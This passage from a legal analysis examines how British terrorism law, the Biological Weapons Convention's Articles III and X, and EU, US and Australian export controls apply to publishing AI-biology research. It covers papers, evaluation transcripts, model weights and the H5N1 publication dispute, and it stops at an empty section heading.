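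In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known proposal for protecting testers. They urged AI developers to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts for doing so. Testers need such a promise because someone who asks a model about pathogens to test it can look just like a malicious user. But the promise is voluntary, and a company cannot waive the criminal law, so a tester with a company's full permission could still need a reasonable excuse under section 58.

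In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can generate images of child sexual abuse, because creating such images is a crime even in a test. The proposal did not cover biological testing, but the same approach could work there. A government could authorise named testers to hold specified material under agreed security conditions. Company employees, who cannot be sure that the word "academic" covers them, would then know whether they were allowed to hold it. However, independent researchers who criticised the government or a powerful company might find it harder to get approval.

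### The example project under American and British law

Under American law, the university team's virus may not be a "biological agent". The words "another living organism" seem to cover it if it infects only bacteria, but it falls outside the definition if it causes no disease or malfunction in any organism. This makes no practical difference, because bona fide research reasonably justifies routine amounts for a study of novices. The British Act covers "any microbial or other biological agent", which includes the virus, so the team relies on its peaceful purpose.

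The written questions, transcripts and model weights are not agents, toxins or delivery systems under section 175, and the British ban on transfers covers only agents and toxins. Section 842(p) could apply to the text if it explains how to make a weapon, but the researchers do not intend anyone to commit a crime. Their legal position would change if a team member sent the transcripts to someone who had written that they wanted them for an attack.

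Under British law, the team may need its academic excuse even to keep the answers before publication, because answers to questions about dangerous pathogens could be useful to a terrorist. The University of Edinburgh strongly advises its researchers to get ethics approval before they access or store terrorism-related material, and to use its secure storage. Following this advice would give the example team dated evidence of its purpose. A student who took a private copy after the project ended would have a weaker excuse, as would an outside contractor who downloaded the answers out of curiosity.

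It is less clear whether the fine-tuned weights are a "record containing information" under section 58. The Act covers electronic records, and the model may be able to reproduce dangerous passages from the literature, but nobody can read those passages directly from the weights. A cautious team would store the weights as securely as the answers.

The government AI institute's partial funding does not by itself make the study an act of the state. If the institute also chose the pathogens and told the team which questions to ask, the written test would probably be attributable to the state. The test would still be lawful under Article I, but the government would have to defend it as its own work.

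## When publishing could count as assistance under Article III

Article III is the part of the Convention most likely to restrict what a government may publish. Under it, a State Party may not transfer the agents, toxins, weapons, equipment or means of delivery described in Article I "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". A State Party also may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a state, a group of states or an international organisation to make or obtain them.

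Article III bans transferring a short list of items, set out in Article I, to any recipient. It also bans helping states or international organisations in any way to make or acquire those items. On the better reading of Article I, information is not on the list, so publishing it is not a prohibited transfer. Information can be a form of help, but the assistance ban applies only if the help goes to a state or an international organisation. Neither ban seems to cover a paper that a terrorist group uses to make a toxin.

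Article III's ban on assistance covers manufacture and acquisition but does not mention development. It can still cover help with a design, because helping to design something also helps with making it.

### How far "any recipient" stretches

Article III follows the model of Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Tuzmukhamedov (2021) compares the two in an introductory note on the Convention for the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law. In the nuclear treaty too, nuclear powers promise not to transfer weapons to any recipient whatsoever, but their promise not to assist covers only states without nuclear weapons. The BWC's drafters extended the promise not to assist to international organisations but not to individuals or private groups, which suggests that they chose the list with some care.

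In the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011), the States Parties reaffirmed that Article III is "sufficiently comprehensive" to cover any recipient "at the international, national or sub-national levels". Goldblat had already read "any recipient whatsoever" as including sub-national groups and individuals. Tuzmukhamedov treats that reading as one authority's assumption and points instead to Security Council Resolution 1540, which in 2004 obliged states not to support non-State actors seeking biological weapons. For transfers, Goldblat's reading is surely right, because "whatsoever" is hard to limit and the States Parties have since agreed with him.

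The assistance ban is much harder to extend in the same way. The word "recipient" appears only in the transfer ban, so the 2011 understanding most naturally applies to that ban. A supporter of a broader reading could answer that the understanding refers to Article III as a whole, and that a treaty meant to exclude biological weapons "completely" can hardly allow a government to assist terrorists. But that reading requires ignoring the treaty's own list of who must not receive assistance, which looks more like amending the treaty than interpreting it. Resolution 1540 fills most of the gap anyway, though this does not prove that the gap existed, since the Security Council also wanted to bind states outside the Convention.

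In *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, Pearson and Sims point out that successive conferences have often reworded these understandings, and that the changes are "not necessarily of equal merit or always progressive". This is another reason not to rely too much on one phrase.

The next paragraph of the 2011 document better supports the view that Article III covers information. It calls for export controls under which states authorise transfers "relevant to the Convention" only when the intended use is not prohibited. This cannot refer only to biological weapons, because States Parties may never authorise their transfer. The States Parties therefore seem to regard Article III as a reason to control ordinary goods and technology that someone could misuse. However, they added that states should not use the article to restrict permitted transfers of "scientific knowledge", which the Convention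 elsewhere asks them to share.

### The argument that publication can be a breach

The argument that publishing can breach Article III rests on four premises. The first is that the publication is an act of the state, or one that the state had to prevent. The second is that sharing knowledge can count as transfer or assistance. The third is that an unidentified reader is still a recipient, and the fourth is that the state's intentions do not matter, because Article III does not mention them. If all four are true, a government breaches the Convention whenever it releases, or fails to stop, a publication that a foreign weapons programme finds useful.

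Article III does not cover most scientific publications because universities and companies publish them, and an ordinary research grant does not turn a paper into an act of the state. A state can also breach its duties by doing nothing, and the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) define a wrongful act as "an action or omission". But an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act, and the duty to prevent in Article IV does not mention transfer or assistance. The 2011 call for export controls is for governments to run a licensing system, which is much less than a promise to stop every harmful disclosure. Publication is therefore clearly an act of the state only when the publisher is a ministry, a government laboratory or a group under the state's direction. The state may also have acted when officials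 license a private release, since granting a licence is an official act.

Sharing knowledge can count as assistance under Article III, but not all useful knowledge does. Zanders (2004), in *A Verification and Transparency Concept for Technology Transfers under the BTWC*, notes that the relevant technologies are often intangible, because they include "data, processes and expertise", and that many advanced countries cite Article III to justify controls on technology. Because the article prohibits assistance "in any way", a government cannot lawfully explain to another how to make a biological weapon, even if it sends no equipment. The phrase does not, however, bring information under the separate ban on transfers. Zanders also argues that acquiring biological weapons is "neither easy, automatic nor inevitable". A programme needs materials, staff and political backing as well as knowledge, so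 a given paper may contribute very little.

How much it matters that a publication is open to everyone seems to depend on what the publisher knew. Someone who downloads a file has received it in any ordinary sense, but the ban on assistance requires a state that gets help, and it is a stretch to say that an author who publishes to the whole world is assisting every government in it. A weather service, for example, does not assist every army that checks its forecasts before an attack. But if a government knows that a foreign programme is stuck on a particular problem and posts the solution on a public website, the fact that anyone could have read it is a poor excuse.

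### What a publishing state would have to know

Article III contains no word such as "knowingly", so a strict reader could conclude that a state breaches it whenever the state's help reaches a weapons programme, however innocently. But "encourage" and "induce" describe things that people normally do on purpose, and "assist" appears in the same list, which suggests that it should be read the same way. A rule that ignored knowledge would also have absurd results. For example, a health ministry that published a study of how a virus spreads would breach the treaty if somebody else misused the study years later.

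The closest general rule on assistance is Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knew the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the helping state committed it. *Aiding and Assisting*, a Chatham House study (Moynihan 2016), reports that the International Court of Justice accepted this rule as customary law in 2007.

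Article 16 is only an analogy here, because Article III is a separate duty with its own wording. The differences cut both ways:

- Article 16 does not cover mere encouragement, but Article III does.
- Article 16 applies only if the assisted state actually commits the wrongful act. Article III can be read as prohibiting the help even if the weapon never works.
- Article 16 requires the assisted state to break its own obligations. Article III bans help to any state, including one that never joined the Convention.

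Article 16 also refers only to help for "another State", and lawyers writing for Just Security have asked whether the rule extends to non-State armed groups. Article 16 therefore does not easily extend the assistance ban to help for terrorists.

On knowledge, Moynihan concludes that a state must be certain, or nearly certain, that the recipient will use its help unlawfully. Wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth despite credible evidence, also counts, but carelessness does not. During the drafting, the Commission did not adopt a Dutch proposal to cover a state that "should have known". The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) set that lower standard, but they are a proposal for how states might share responsibility for an injury, so they are weaker evidence of existing law.

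Even the lower standard would protect most publications. A government institute that releases a study of AI and biology knows that someone might misuse it, but this general awareness of risk is not enough under either standard, because both require knowledge of the circumstances of an actual wrongful act.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 16 also requires intent. The article does not mention it, but the Commission's commentary does, and Moynihan thinks both knowledge and intent are necessary. For Article III, requiring the helper to want the weapon would be too lenient, because a government that sold its expertise to a weapons programme purely for the money could claim that it did not want the weapon built. The two positions are closer if intent includes awareness that something will happen in the ordinary course of events, as it does in the statute of the International Criminal Court.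 A sensible reading of Article III would therefore require the helper to know with near certainty, or be wilfully blind to the fact, that a state will use the help to make or acquire a prohibited weapon, but would not require the helper to want that result.

A government may also know more than its AI researchers do. Moynihan considers a state to know whatever is known by anyone whose acts are legally attributed to it. Suppose a government AI institute publishes a technical answer in good faith, while the country's intelligence service knows that a foreign programme needs that answer. The institute's good faith might not protect the state. An institute therefore has a practical reason to consult security officials before it releases detailed material, although Article 16 imposes no general duty to enquire.

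No court or Review Conference has decided whether publication can be assistance, whether the assistance ban covers help to private groups, or what a state must know. In 2012, after a dispute over two bird flu papers, the Convention's secretariat gave governments a list of potentially relevant understandings in *Making avian influenza aerosol-transmissible in mammals* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2012). The list concerned oversight, education and awareness, and included nothing agreed under Article III. That omission is consistent with treating risky publications as a matter for national oversight, but it proves little because the secretariat has no power to interpret the treaty. A future dispute might not produce a ruling either. When Russia brought allegations about laboratories in Ukraine to a formal consultation in 2022, the States Parties could not agree whether the allegations had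 merit, as Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts.

### Five disclosures compared

A general finding that language models help novices in the laboratory is plainly outside Article III, even if a ministry announces it, because it gives no help with making anything. Encouraging a state to acquire a weapon means urging it to do so or supporting its efforts. A warning about a risk does neither, though a foreign government might feel encouraged if it concludes from the warning that biological weapons have become easier to build.

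Test questions published without answers also fall outside the ban on assistance, or very nearly so. Publishing the answers comes closer to assistance. Moynihan's account of Article 16 requires a significant contribution to the wrongful act, and an examination usually covers scattered points of knowledge that a state's own specialists may already have. But a single answer could solve the problem holding up a weapons programme. A claim of assistance would be arguable if the government that published the answer knew this, and weak if it did not.

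The case for assistance is stronger when a publisher releases full transcripts of dangerous answers, because a conversation can connect separate facts into a procedure and correct a user's mistakes. If a foreign programme could have got the same answers by questioning the model itself, the transcripts contributed less, but publishing them could still be assistance, because Article 16 does not require help to be essential to the wrongful act. Errors in the transcripts would weaken the case more, since advice that misdirects a laboratory contributes little to a weapon.

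Open model weights are difficult to assess as assistance because the publisher releases a capacity rather than a particular piece of advice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that publicly released weights let others reuse what the model has learned. Releasing a general model is best compared to giving another state broad aid. In one of Moynihan's examples, a government donates ten jeeps for traffic policing, which frees the recipient's other jeeps for use in human rights abuses. Moynihan doubts that the donor has contributed enough to be responsible. A general model that improves a country's science as a whole is similarly remote from any weapon its government may be building. There is an arguable case for assistance if a state releases a model specialised in the relevant biology and knows which weapons programme plans to use it.

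A state that learns of the misuse a year after releasing model weights cannot recall the copies, and what it learns later does not change what it knew when it published them. But if it goes on supplying improved versions, it makes each new release knowing about the misuse.

A private briefing to a foreign ministry is the disclosure most likely to be a clear breach of Article III. The recipient is a state, the briefing can address its specific difficulties, and the official giving it can find out what the ministry wants. If that official knows that the ministry is acquiring a biological weapon and explains how to make the agent, the briefing falls within the plain words of Article III. The same briefing is lawful if the ministry is preparing vaccines or protective measures. An official who has credible reports of a weapons programme and decides not to read them falls between these cases. Security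 advisers usually prefer a closed briefing to open publication because fewer people can misuse the contents, but the closed briefing carries the greater legal risk under Article III because it leaves little doubt about whom the state was helping.

A private researcher who gave such a briefing would not put the state in breach unless the state had directed or knowingly authorised it. The researcher could still face prosecution under laws such as the German and Swiss bans on encouraging or promoting weapons work.

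### What the example team wants to release

The university team would be publishing on its own account, even with partial funding from the government AI institute, so Article III does not apply directly to any of its releases. That could change if the institute published the material on its own website or directed the team to release it.

Even then, the paper would plainly fall outside Article III, because it reports how novices performed and not how to make a weapon. The same is true of the transcripts of the laboratory trial, which concern routine work with a harmless virus. The questions about dangerous pathogens would raise little difficulty on their own, but the transcripts of the written test contain the model's answers to them, so the institute should assess the questions and those transcripts together. Publishing both could arguably count as assistance only if the answers could contribute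 significantly to a weapon and the government knew that a particular state would use them that way, or refused to find out.

Publishing the fine-tuned weights is less likely to breach Article III than publishing those transcripts, as long as the model offers only general help with biology. Nothing suggests that a weapons programme is waiting to use the model. The institute would need to reassess publication if its tests showed that the model could solve specific problems in producing a pathogen.

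A request for private access would need more care than the public release. If a foreign defence ministry asked for the unpublished transcripts and a call with the researchers, the institute would be dealing with a known state and should find out the ministry's purpose before agreeing.

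## Export licences for papers, code and model weights

Governments carry out Article III mainly through export controls, which require a licence for sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Kanetake's *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* identifies the article's ban on transfers as the legal basis for these controls in biology. The controls go further than the ban, because a vial, a fermenter or a few pages of a manuscript can need a licence even if nobody intends to misuse them. The exporter must apply for the licence, and Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) point out in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that exporters include universities as well as companies.

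### How a paper can need a licence

Many of the lists of controlled biological items come from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that supplier states set up in 1985 in response to the Iran–Iraq war. Its members agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, and apply them through national controls. In 2002 they decided to control "the intangible transfer of information and knowledge" as well (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*).

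The European Union's list is an annex to its regulation on dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. The list names viruses, bacteria and toxins individually. A separate entry covers the "technology" for developing or producing them, which the regulation defines as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods". The information must also be "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list.

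*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guide for researchers, uses a special grade of steel to show when a paper contains controlled technology. A paper that describes the steel without explaining how to make it contains none, but a paper with a new production process may. By the same reasoning, a study of how a listed virus spreads through a hospital needs no licence, but a paper on a new method of producing the virus might. The Commission expects that a whole publication will rarely meet the definition of controlled technology, and that only the passages that do will need a licence.

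Purpose is decisive under Article I, but it does not affect whether a passage is controlled technology. Officials consider it only when deciding whether to grant a licence. Catch-all controls also allow authorities to require a licence for unlisted items if they suspect a link to a weapons programme.

The EU regulation exempts technology already "in the public domain", meaning technology available without restrictions on its further spread. It also exempts "basic scientific research", which aims principally at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily at a practical objective.

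The public-domain exemption lets anyone send a published paper anywhere, but it does not cover the act of publishing a new one. An unpublished paper is not yet in the public domain, and putting it on a website that people outside the EU can read counts as an export. The Commission's guide confirms that an intention to publish is not enough, and that releasing controlled technology without a licence could itself be a violation. Other researchers may then use the text freely, even if its release broke the law. The exemption thus protects people who repeat published work, while researchers with new findings have to rely on the exemption for basic research.

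The exemption for basic research is hard to apply. The Commission suggests rating how close the work is to practical use on a nine-step scale that NASA devised for space technology. Results from the first two steps usually count as basic research, and those from above the fourth do not. Results from steps three and four are decided case by case. Industry funding counts against the exemption but does not rule it out.

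### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier sent a manuscript to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent one with similar results to *Nature*.

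The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but withholding the details that would let others repeat the experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication, so this was only a request. Authorised researchers would still have received the full methods, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. In January 2012 flu scientists agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

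A World Health Organization meeting in February, which both Fouchier and Kawaoka attended, recommended publishing the papers in full. The participants thought the findings could help health authorities detect dangerous strains early and that redaction was unworkable. In March the NSABB reversed its advice after considering revised manuscripts and new evidence about how useful the findings were for surveillance. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, reports that a majority supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, while Fouchier's passed by 12 votes to 6, subject to some clarifications. The minority believed that Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term and doubted that disease surveillance was good enough to benefit from it.

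By then the Dutch government had become involved. According to *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a presentation at a BWC meeting (van der Bruggen, 2015), the American debate had taken the government by surprise, and it saw an export licence as the only instrument available. The virus was on the EU list and *Science* is an American journal, so the government held that sending the manuscript was an export of controlled technology. No European government had required a licence for a scientific manuscript before.

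Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said, in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Henk Bleker, the responsible state secretary, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the licence requirement was not a ban on publication, but exporting without a licence carried a penalty of up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later. Kawaoka's paper appeared online in *Nature* within weeks, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

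The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. It argued that the work was basic research into how flu viruses become transmissible, and that its methods were already in the public domain because other scientists had published them. The ministry replied that the individual experiments had practical aims, whatever the project's overall goal, and that the known methods had produced new results.

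On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on both points. It held that officials should read exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to prevent the spread of weapons. The court considered making a flu strain transmissible between mammals a practical goal, and said scientists could not decide for themselves that their work was basic. It also found that the researchers' choices had led to new findings, and it treated the willingness of *Science* to publish them as evidence of novelty.

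The court's reasoning about novelty fits the wording of the regulation, but it means hardly any original paper can use the public-domain exemption. The court's reasoning about practical goals is weaker, because almost every experiment has a practical goal in the narrow sense of making something happen in a laboratory. This test could therefore leave very little experimental work exempt. Charatsis notes that the standard international manual on research statistics includes a category of "oriented" basic research, which seeks general knowledge that may help solve a practical problem later. Fouchier's work could plausibly have fitted that description.

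The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the judgment on 18 June 2015 without deciding whether the work was basic research. It said that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received the licence without conditions and winning could not improve his position. His interest in guidance for future cases was not enough to justify hearing it.

The Dutch courts did not stop the government from requiring an export licence to publish life science research, but the only judgment that endorsed the requirement no longer stands. The courts left undecided whether research of this kind is basic research and whether publishing it needs a licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the Dutch government felt the litigation had vindicated its approach, but that claim goes further than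 the rulings support. In August 2015 van der Bruggen told the BWC meeting that the legal basis was still unclear.

The case also left practical problems. A manuscript passes between authors, editors and reviewers, often in several countries, and each of them might be an exporter. The Dutch authorities settled on the author, who could withdraw the paper at any time before publication. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens, so requiring a licence for each would greatly increase officials' work and delay scientists.

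Enemark objects that the government could only allow or prevent full publication. He proposes a third option, a licence to send the complete findings to named recipients abroad who need them for public health. He concedes that recipients could still pass the text on, but far fewer people would see it than if a leading journal published it.

### Publication rules in the EU, the United States and Australia

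In 2021 a new EU regulation replaced the one in the Dutch case, but it kept the definitions at the centre of the dispute. The Commission's guide discusses a researcher who wants to send an article containing controlled electronics technology to an American journal. A general licence covers exports of that technology to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because they know the journal will make the article available worldwide. The guide advises asking the national authority whether to amend or omit the sensitive passages, restrict access to them or apply for an individual licence.

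American law treats an intention to publish much more favourably. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover most dual-use items, do not apply to published technology or to technology that arises from "fundamental research" and is intended for publication. Fundamental research can be basic or applied if its results are ordinarily published and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The regulations also exclude manuscripts and datasets that authors send to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing them. Charatsis concludes that the bird flu manuscripts qualified as fundamental research, which helps explain why the US government turned to an advisory board.

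The American exemption depends on openness. Researchers who intend to publish everything usually need no licence, but if they agree with a sponsor to withhold a sensitive part, that part can lose the exemption. After the H5N1 dispute, Orr, a biologist at the US Commerce Department, urged researchers in *How not to "run afowl" of deemed export regulations* to consider beforehand whether a project could move from open research into work they would not publish. Charatsis makes a related criticism, that commercial secrecy is a poor sign of danger and that an academic breakthrough can be dangerous without being secret.

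Australia has separate rules for publishing technology and for supplying it to someone abroad. Under the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012, publishing technology requires approval only if it is on the military part of the control list. Most listed pathogens are on the dual-use part, and technology from that part can be published without approval unless the defence minister prohibits a particular publication that would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. The Act also exempts supplies of dual-use technology made in preparation for publication, such as sending a draft to a reviewer. This avoids the European circularity because publishing is not treated as just another export, but it also gives the minister a direct power to censor individual publications.

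The three systems also differ when no information crosses a border. In the United States, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Australia created a similar offence in 2024, with exceptions for people from many partner countries and for fundamental research. Under EU law, control generally depends on where the information goes, so a conversation in Rotterdam with a visiting scientist is not usually an export, though technical assistance to a visitor may need approval if it is linked to weapons. A telephone call to the same scientist at home outside the EU can be an export, because the regulation covers spoken descriptions of technology.

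| Activity involving new technology for a listed pathogen | European Union | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing it | Licence, unless the work is basic research | No licence for fundamental research | No permit, but the minister can prohibit publication |
| Sending a draft to a co-author abroad | Licence, unless the work is basic research | No licence if the authors intend to publish | No permit if the purpose is to prepare for publication |
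| Showing withheld results to a foreign colleague at home | Not usually an export | Can need a licence as a deemed export | Can need a permit, with exceptions |

### Weights, training data and transcripts

The biological control lists predate today's AI models, so their terms fit model weights poorly. EU law defines software as a collection of programs, and many of its software entries cover only programs designed or modified for listed items. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so they are arguably not software. In 2021 the United States added a control on software for DNA synthesis machines, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. A genome model such as Evo 2 does some of the same design work, but its developers did not make it for those machines, so that entry probably does not cover it.

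Weights could also count as technology if they contain the specific information needed to produce a listed pathogen. A supporter of this view would compare them to an encrypted disk, which can hold a controlled document even though nobody can read it directly. The comparison works for a model trained on unpublished production methods that it reliably reproduces, but not for a general model, whose weights are not peculiarly responsible for producing any particular pathogen. If the training material was already public, the exporter can also cite the Commission's statement that including public information does not automatically make new research output controlled. The Haarlem court's reasoning limits that argument, because a model might combine known facts into a method that nobody has published.

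The United States briefly planned to control exports of model weights directly. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added an export-control entry for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The entry covered only unpublished weights, so a developer could end the control by publishing them. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it.

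That control would have been a poor tool for biosecurity anyway, because it was based on computing power rather than biological ability. Training Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold. The rule would not have covered a small model even if it gave better help with pathogens than a large one. Whatever a model's size, the department can also restrict exports for biological weapons purposes, and can inform a developer that a particular export needs a licence even if no list names the item. These powers are far more useful for closed models than for open ones, because American export rules generally exclude published technology and software.

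Fine-tuning data are easier to classify than weights because people can read them. A collection of published articles or public gene sequences is in the public domain. Unpublished laboratory records on producing a listed virus may be controlled technology, and adding them to a large dataset does not change that. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced controls on some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because they can generate biological data for training AI. Those controls apply to the instruments and related technology, not to every dataset the instruments produce.

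Evaluation transcripts need the closest reading. A model's answer can be controlled technology if it contains correct, specific and unpublished information on producing a listed pathogen. The definition covers such information whether or not a human wrote it. Most answers probably repeat published sources or are too general to qualify, but a team needs expert review to be sure, since a fluent answer may be wrong and an unfamiliar one may already be in the literature.

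Researchers should not leave this classification to an AI assistant. Smith and colleagues report that general-purpose assistants often misclassify an item when given the control lists and a technical description, partly because the lists contain many layers of conditions and exceptions. Some institutions instead use guided questionnaires and send difficult cases to compliance staff.

### The example project with a co-author in Brazil

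Suppose the university team works in an EU country and one co-author is in Brazil. The team would make its first export well before publication, when it emails the co-author a draft or gives them access to a shared folder. It should therefore check its material for controlled technology before sharing files.

The paper needs no licence, and the laboratory transcripts very likely don't need one either. The harmless virus is not on the list, so information on growing it is not technology for a listed pathogen. The questions from the written test are unlikely to contain enough detail to count as such technology.

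The model's answers about dangerous pathogens could need a licence. The team should pick out those that describe how to produce a listed pathogen, and ask a specialist whether they are specific and whether the information is already public. If any are specific and not already public, the team could argue that they come from basic research into how people learn with AI. Under the Haarlem court's approach, a national authority might reject this argument, because measuring whether a model helps novices has an obvious practical use. The team should therefore ask the authority for a decision or remove those answers from the shared folder.

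The weights of the fine-tuned model probably need no licence either, because the team did not design it to produce any listed item. If the training literature included unpublished methods from a partner laboratory, the team would have to test whether the model reproduces them. The team should also reconsider whether it needs a licence if the Brazilian co-author asked for help on behalf of a laboratory with suspected links to a weapons programme, because a catch-all control could then apply even to unlisted files.

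A team in the United States could send the same draft and transcripts to Brazil without a licence if it was doing fundamental research and meant to publish them. If the team agreed with the government AI institute to keep the dangerous answers confidential, those answers could become export-controlled, and showing them to a foreign student in the same building might require a licence. An Australian team could also share the material with its co-author to prepare for publication, unless the minister prohibited publication.

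In the EU, the team might publish the paper and give the dangerous answers only to approved researchers. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but the answers would not enter the public domain, because not everyone could obtain them. If the answers contained controlled technology, the team would need a licence that covered each approved researcher outside the EU.

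## The duty to exchange knowledge under Article X

A government that refuses a licence to send biological data abroad also has to justify the refusal under Article X. Under that article, States Parties promise to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials, and scientific and technological information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins, and each has a right to take part in that exchange. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing biological discoveries and applying them to prevent disease. A second paragraph requires states to implement the Convention in a way "designed to avoid hampering" each other's economic or technological development and peaceful work in biology.

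Facilitating an exchange means making it easier, so a state does not promise to hand over any particular item, and the article sets no minimum. The right to take part belongs to States Parties, so a scientist who cannot download a foreign dataset has no claim under Article X, though the scientist's government could complain. The word "designed" concerns how a state sets up its controls. One mistaken refusal is probably not a breach, but a licensing system that routinely turned down peaceful requests might be.

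*BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with delegations and other experts, traces the article to a draft that Soviet-bloc states submitted in 1971. Its language largely mirrored that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was also the model for Article III. Non-aligned countries then proposed the duty to cooperate in developing and applying discoveries, apparently without much opposition. The article gave countries that had never considered a biological weapons programme a reason to join, which helps explain why many of them regard it as what they were promised in return for joining.

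AI models and datasets fit Article X better than they fit the prohibitions, because a sequence file is scientific information and model weights arguably are too. But Article X covers only information for the use of biological agents and toxins, and its duty to cooperate concerns discoveries in biology. A genome model such as Evo 2 probably falls within that wording, but it is doubtful that a general chatbot does just because it can answer some virology questions.

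### What the States Parties agreed in 2011

The BWC Seventh Review Conference called for export controls to implement Article III. It added that states should not use that article "to impose restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers of knowledge, technology, equipment and materials under Article X for purposes "consistent with the objectives and provisions of the Convention".

Purpose is therefore the test for both allowing and refusing a transfer. Licensing is compatible with Article X because officials cannot learn a transfer's purpose without asking. The understanding does not settle who decides when the exporting and importing governments disagree about the purpose, or how much doubt justifies a refusal.

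Under Article X, the conference recognised that advances in biotechnology increase the potential for both cooperation and misuse. It urged countries with advanced biotechnology to promote technology transfer "on an equal and non-discriminatory basis", especially with less advanced countries. The same sentence urged them to keep the spread of scientific knowledge in line with the treaty's "peaceful object and purpose", so the two requests should be read together.

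### Publication in the yearly declarations

The Convention's declaration system also supports openness. States Parties have agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are declarations about matters such as laboratories, biodefence work and national laws.

CBM C is headed "Encouragement of publication of results and promotion of use of knowledge". It is often called form C, although it has no questionnaire of its own. The measure calls for "publication of results of biological research directly related to the Convention" in journals "generally available to States parties", and for the use of that knowledge for permitted purposes. It recommends that basic research in the biosciences "should generally be unclassified", and that applied research should be unclassified "to the extent possible, without infringing on national and commercial interests".

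That qualification is broad enough for a company to cite its commercial interests and a government to cite national security. The recommendation is about classification, a government's decision to keep something secret, so it does not address a company that never releases a dataset. It is also limited to biological research. A trial in which novices grow cells probably qualifies if it is directly related to the Convention, but a written test of a language model is harder to describe as biological research.

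Form A covers publication more directly. A state with a biodefence programme has to complete a form for each facility, governmental or not, that devotes a substantial part of its resources to the programme. One item reads "Briefly describe the publication policy of the facility", and the next calls for a list of the past year's publicly available papers and reports. A facility that withholds some results can complete both items truthfully, since the form does not require it to publish everything.

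An AI company with one small biodefence contract would not normally appear on form A, but a contractor that does little besides biodefence work should. It is less clear whether government AI institutes should appear. The form's list of biodefence activities includes detection, treatment and studies of how pathogens cause disease. Testing language models is not on the list, though the list ends with "other related research". A government that wanted to reassure others could declare such testing anyway.

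### The dispute over export controls and sanctions

Many developing countries argue that export controls, sanctions and selective access to new technology breach Article X. According to *BWC Article X*, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela often lead this criticism. They object particularly to American sanctions and embargoes, which they say keep out essential biological and medical supplies. Some also complain that richer states cooperate too little, or do not provide the emerging biotechnology that poorer states request. The accused governments reply that they run many cooperation projects and do not restrict transfers for legitimate purposes. They regard export controls as part of their duty under Article III.

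Neither position is right about every restriction. Article III does not by itself require a state to refuse to export an ordinary fermenter or a genome dataset, unless the exporter knows another state will use it to make a weapon. But in 2011 all sides accepted that the article calls for export controls. A refusal based on evidence of a weapons programme is easy to defend under Article III, but a broad embargo imposed for unrelated political reasons is much harder to justify because it applies regardless of how the recipient intends to use the goods.

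The argument continues because there is no agreed standard. During the protocol negotiations that collapsed in 2001, some governments wanted to remove all restrictions on transfers between States Parties, and some wanted a body to rule on refused transfers, but neither proposal succeeded. The public record doesn't help much either. The States Parties have encouraged biennial reports on Article X since 2011, but the study found only 39, from 12 States Parties, the European Union and a multinational partnership against weapons of mass destruction.

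Cooperation can also attract suspicion. In 2022, Russia accused American-supported laboratories in Ukraine of weapons work. Several governments described the laboratories as prime examples of the cooperation called for in Article X and warned that such accusations could discourage similar partnerships.

### The paragraph on transfer restrictions in August 2026

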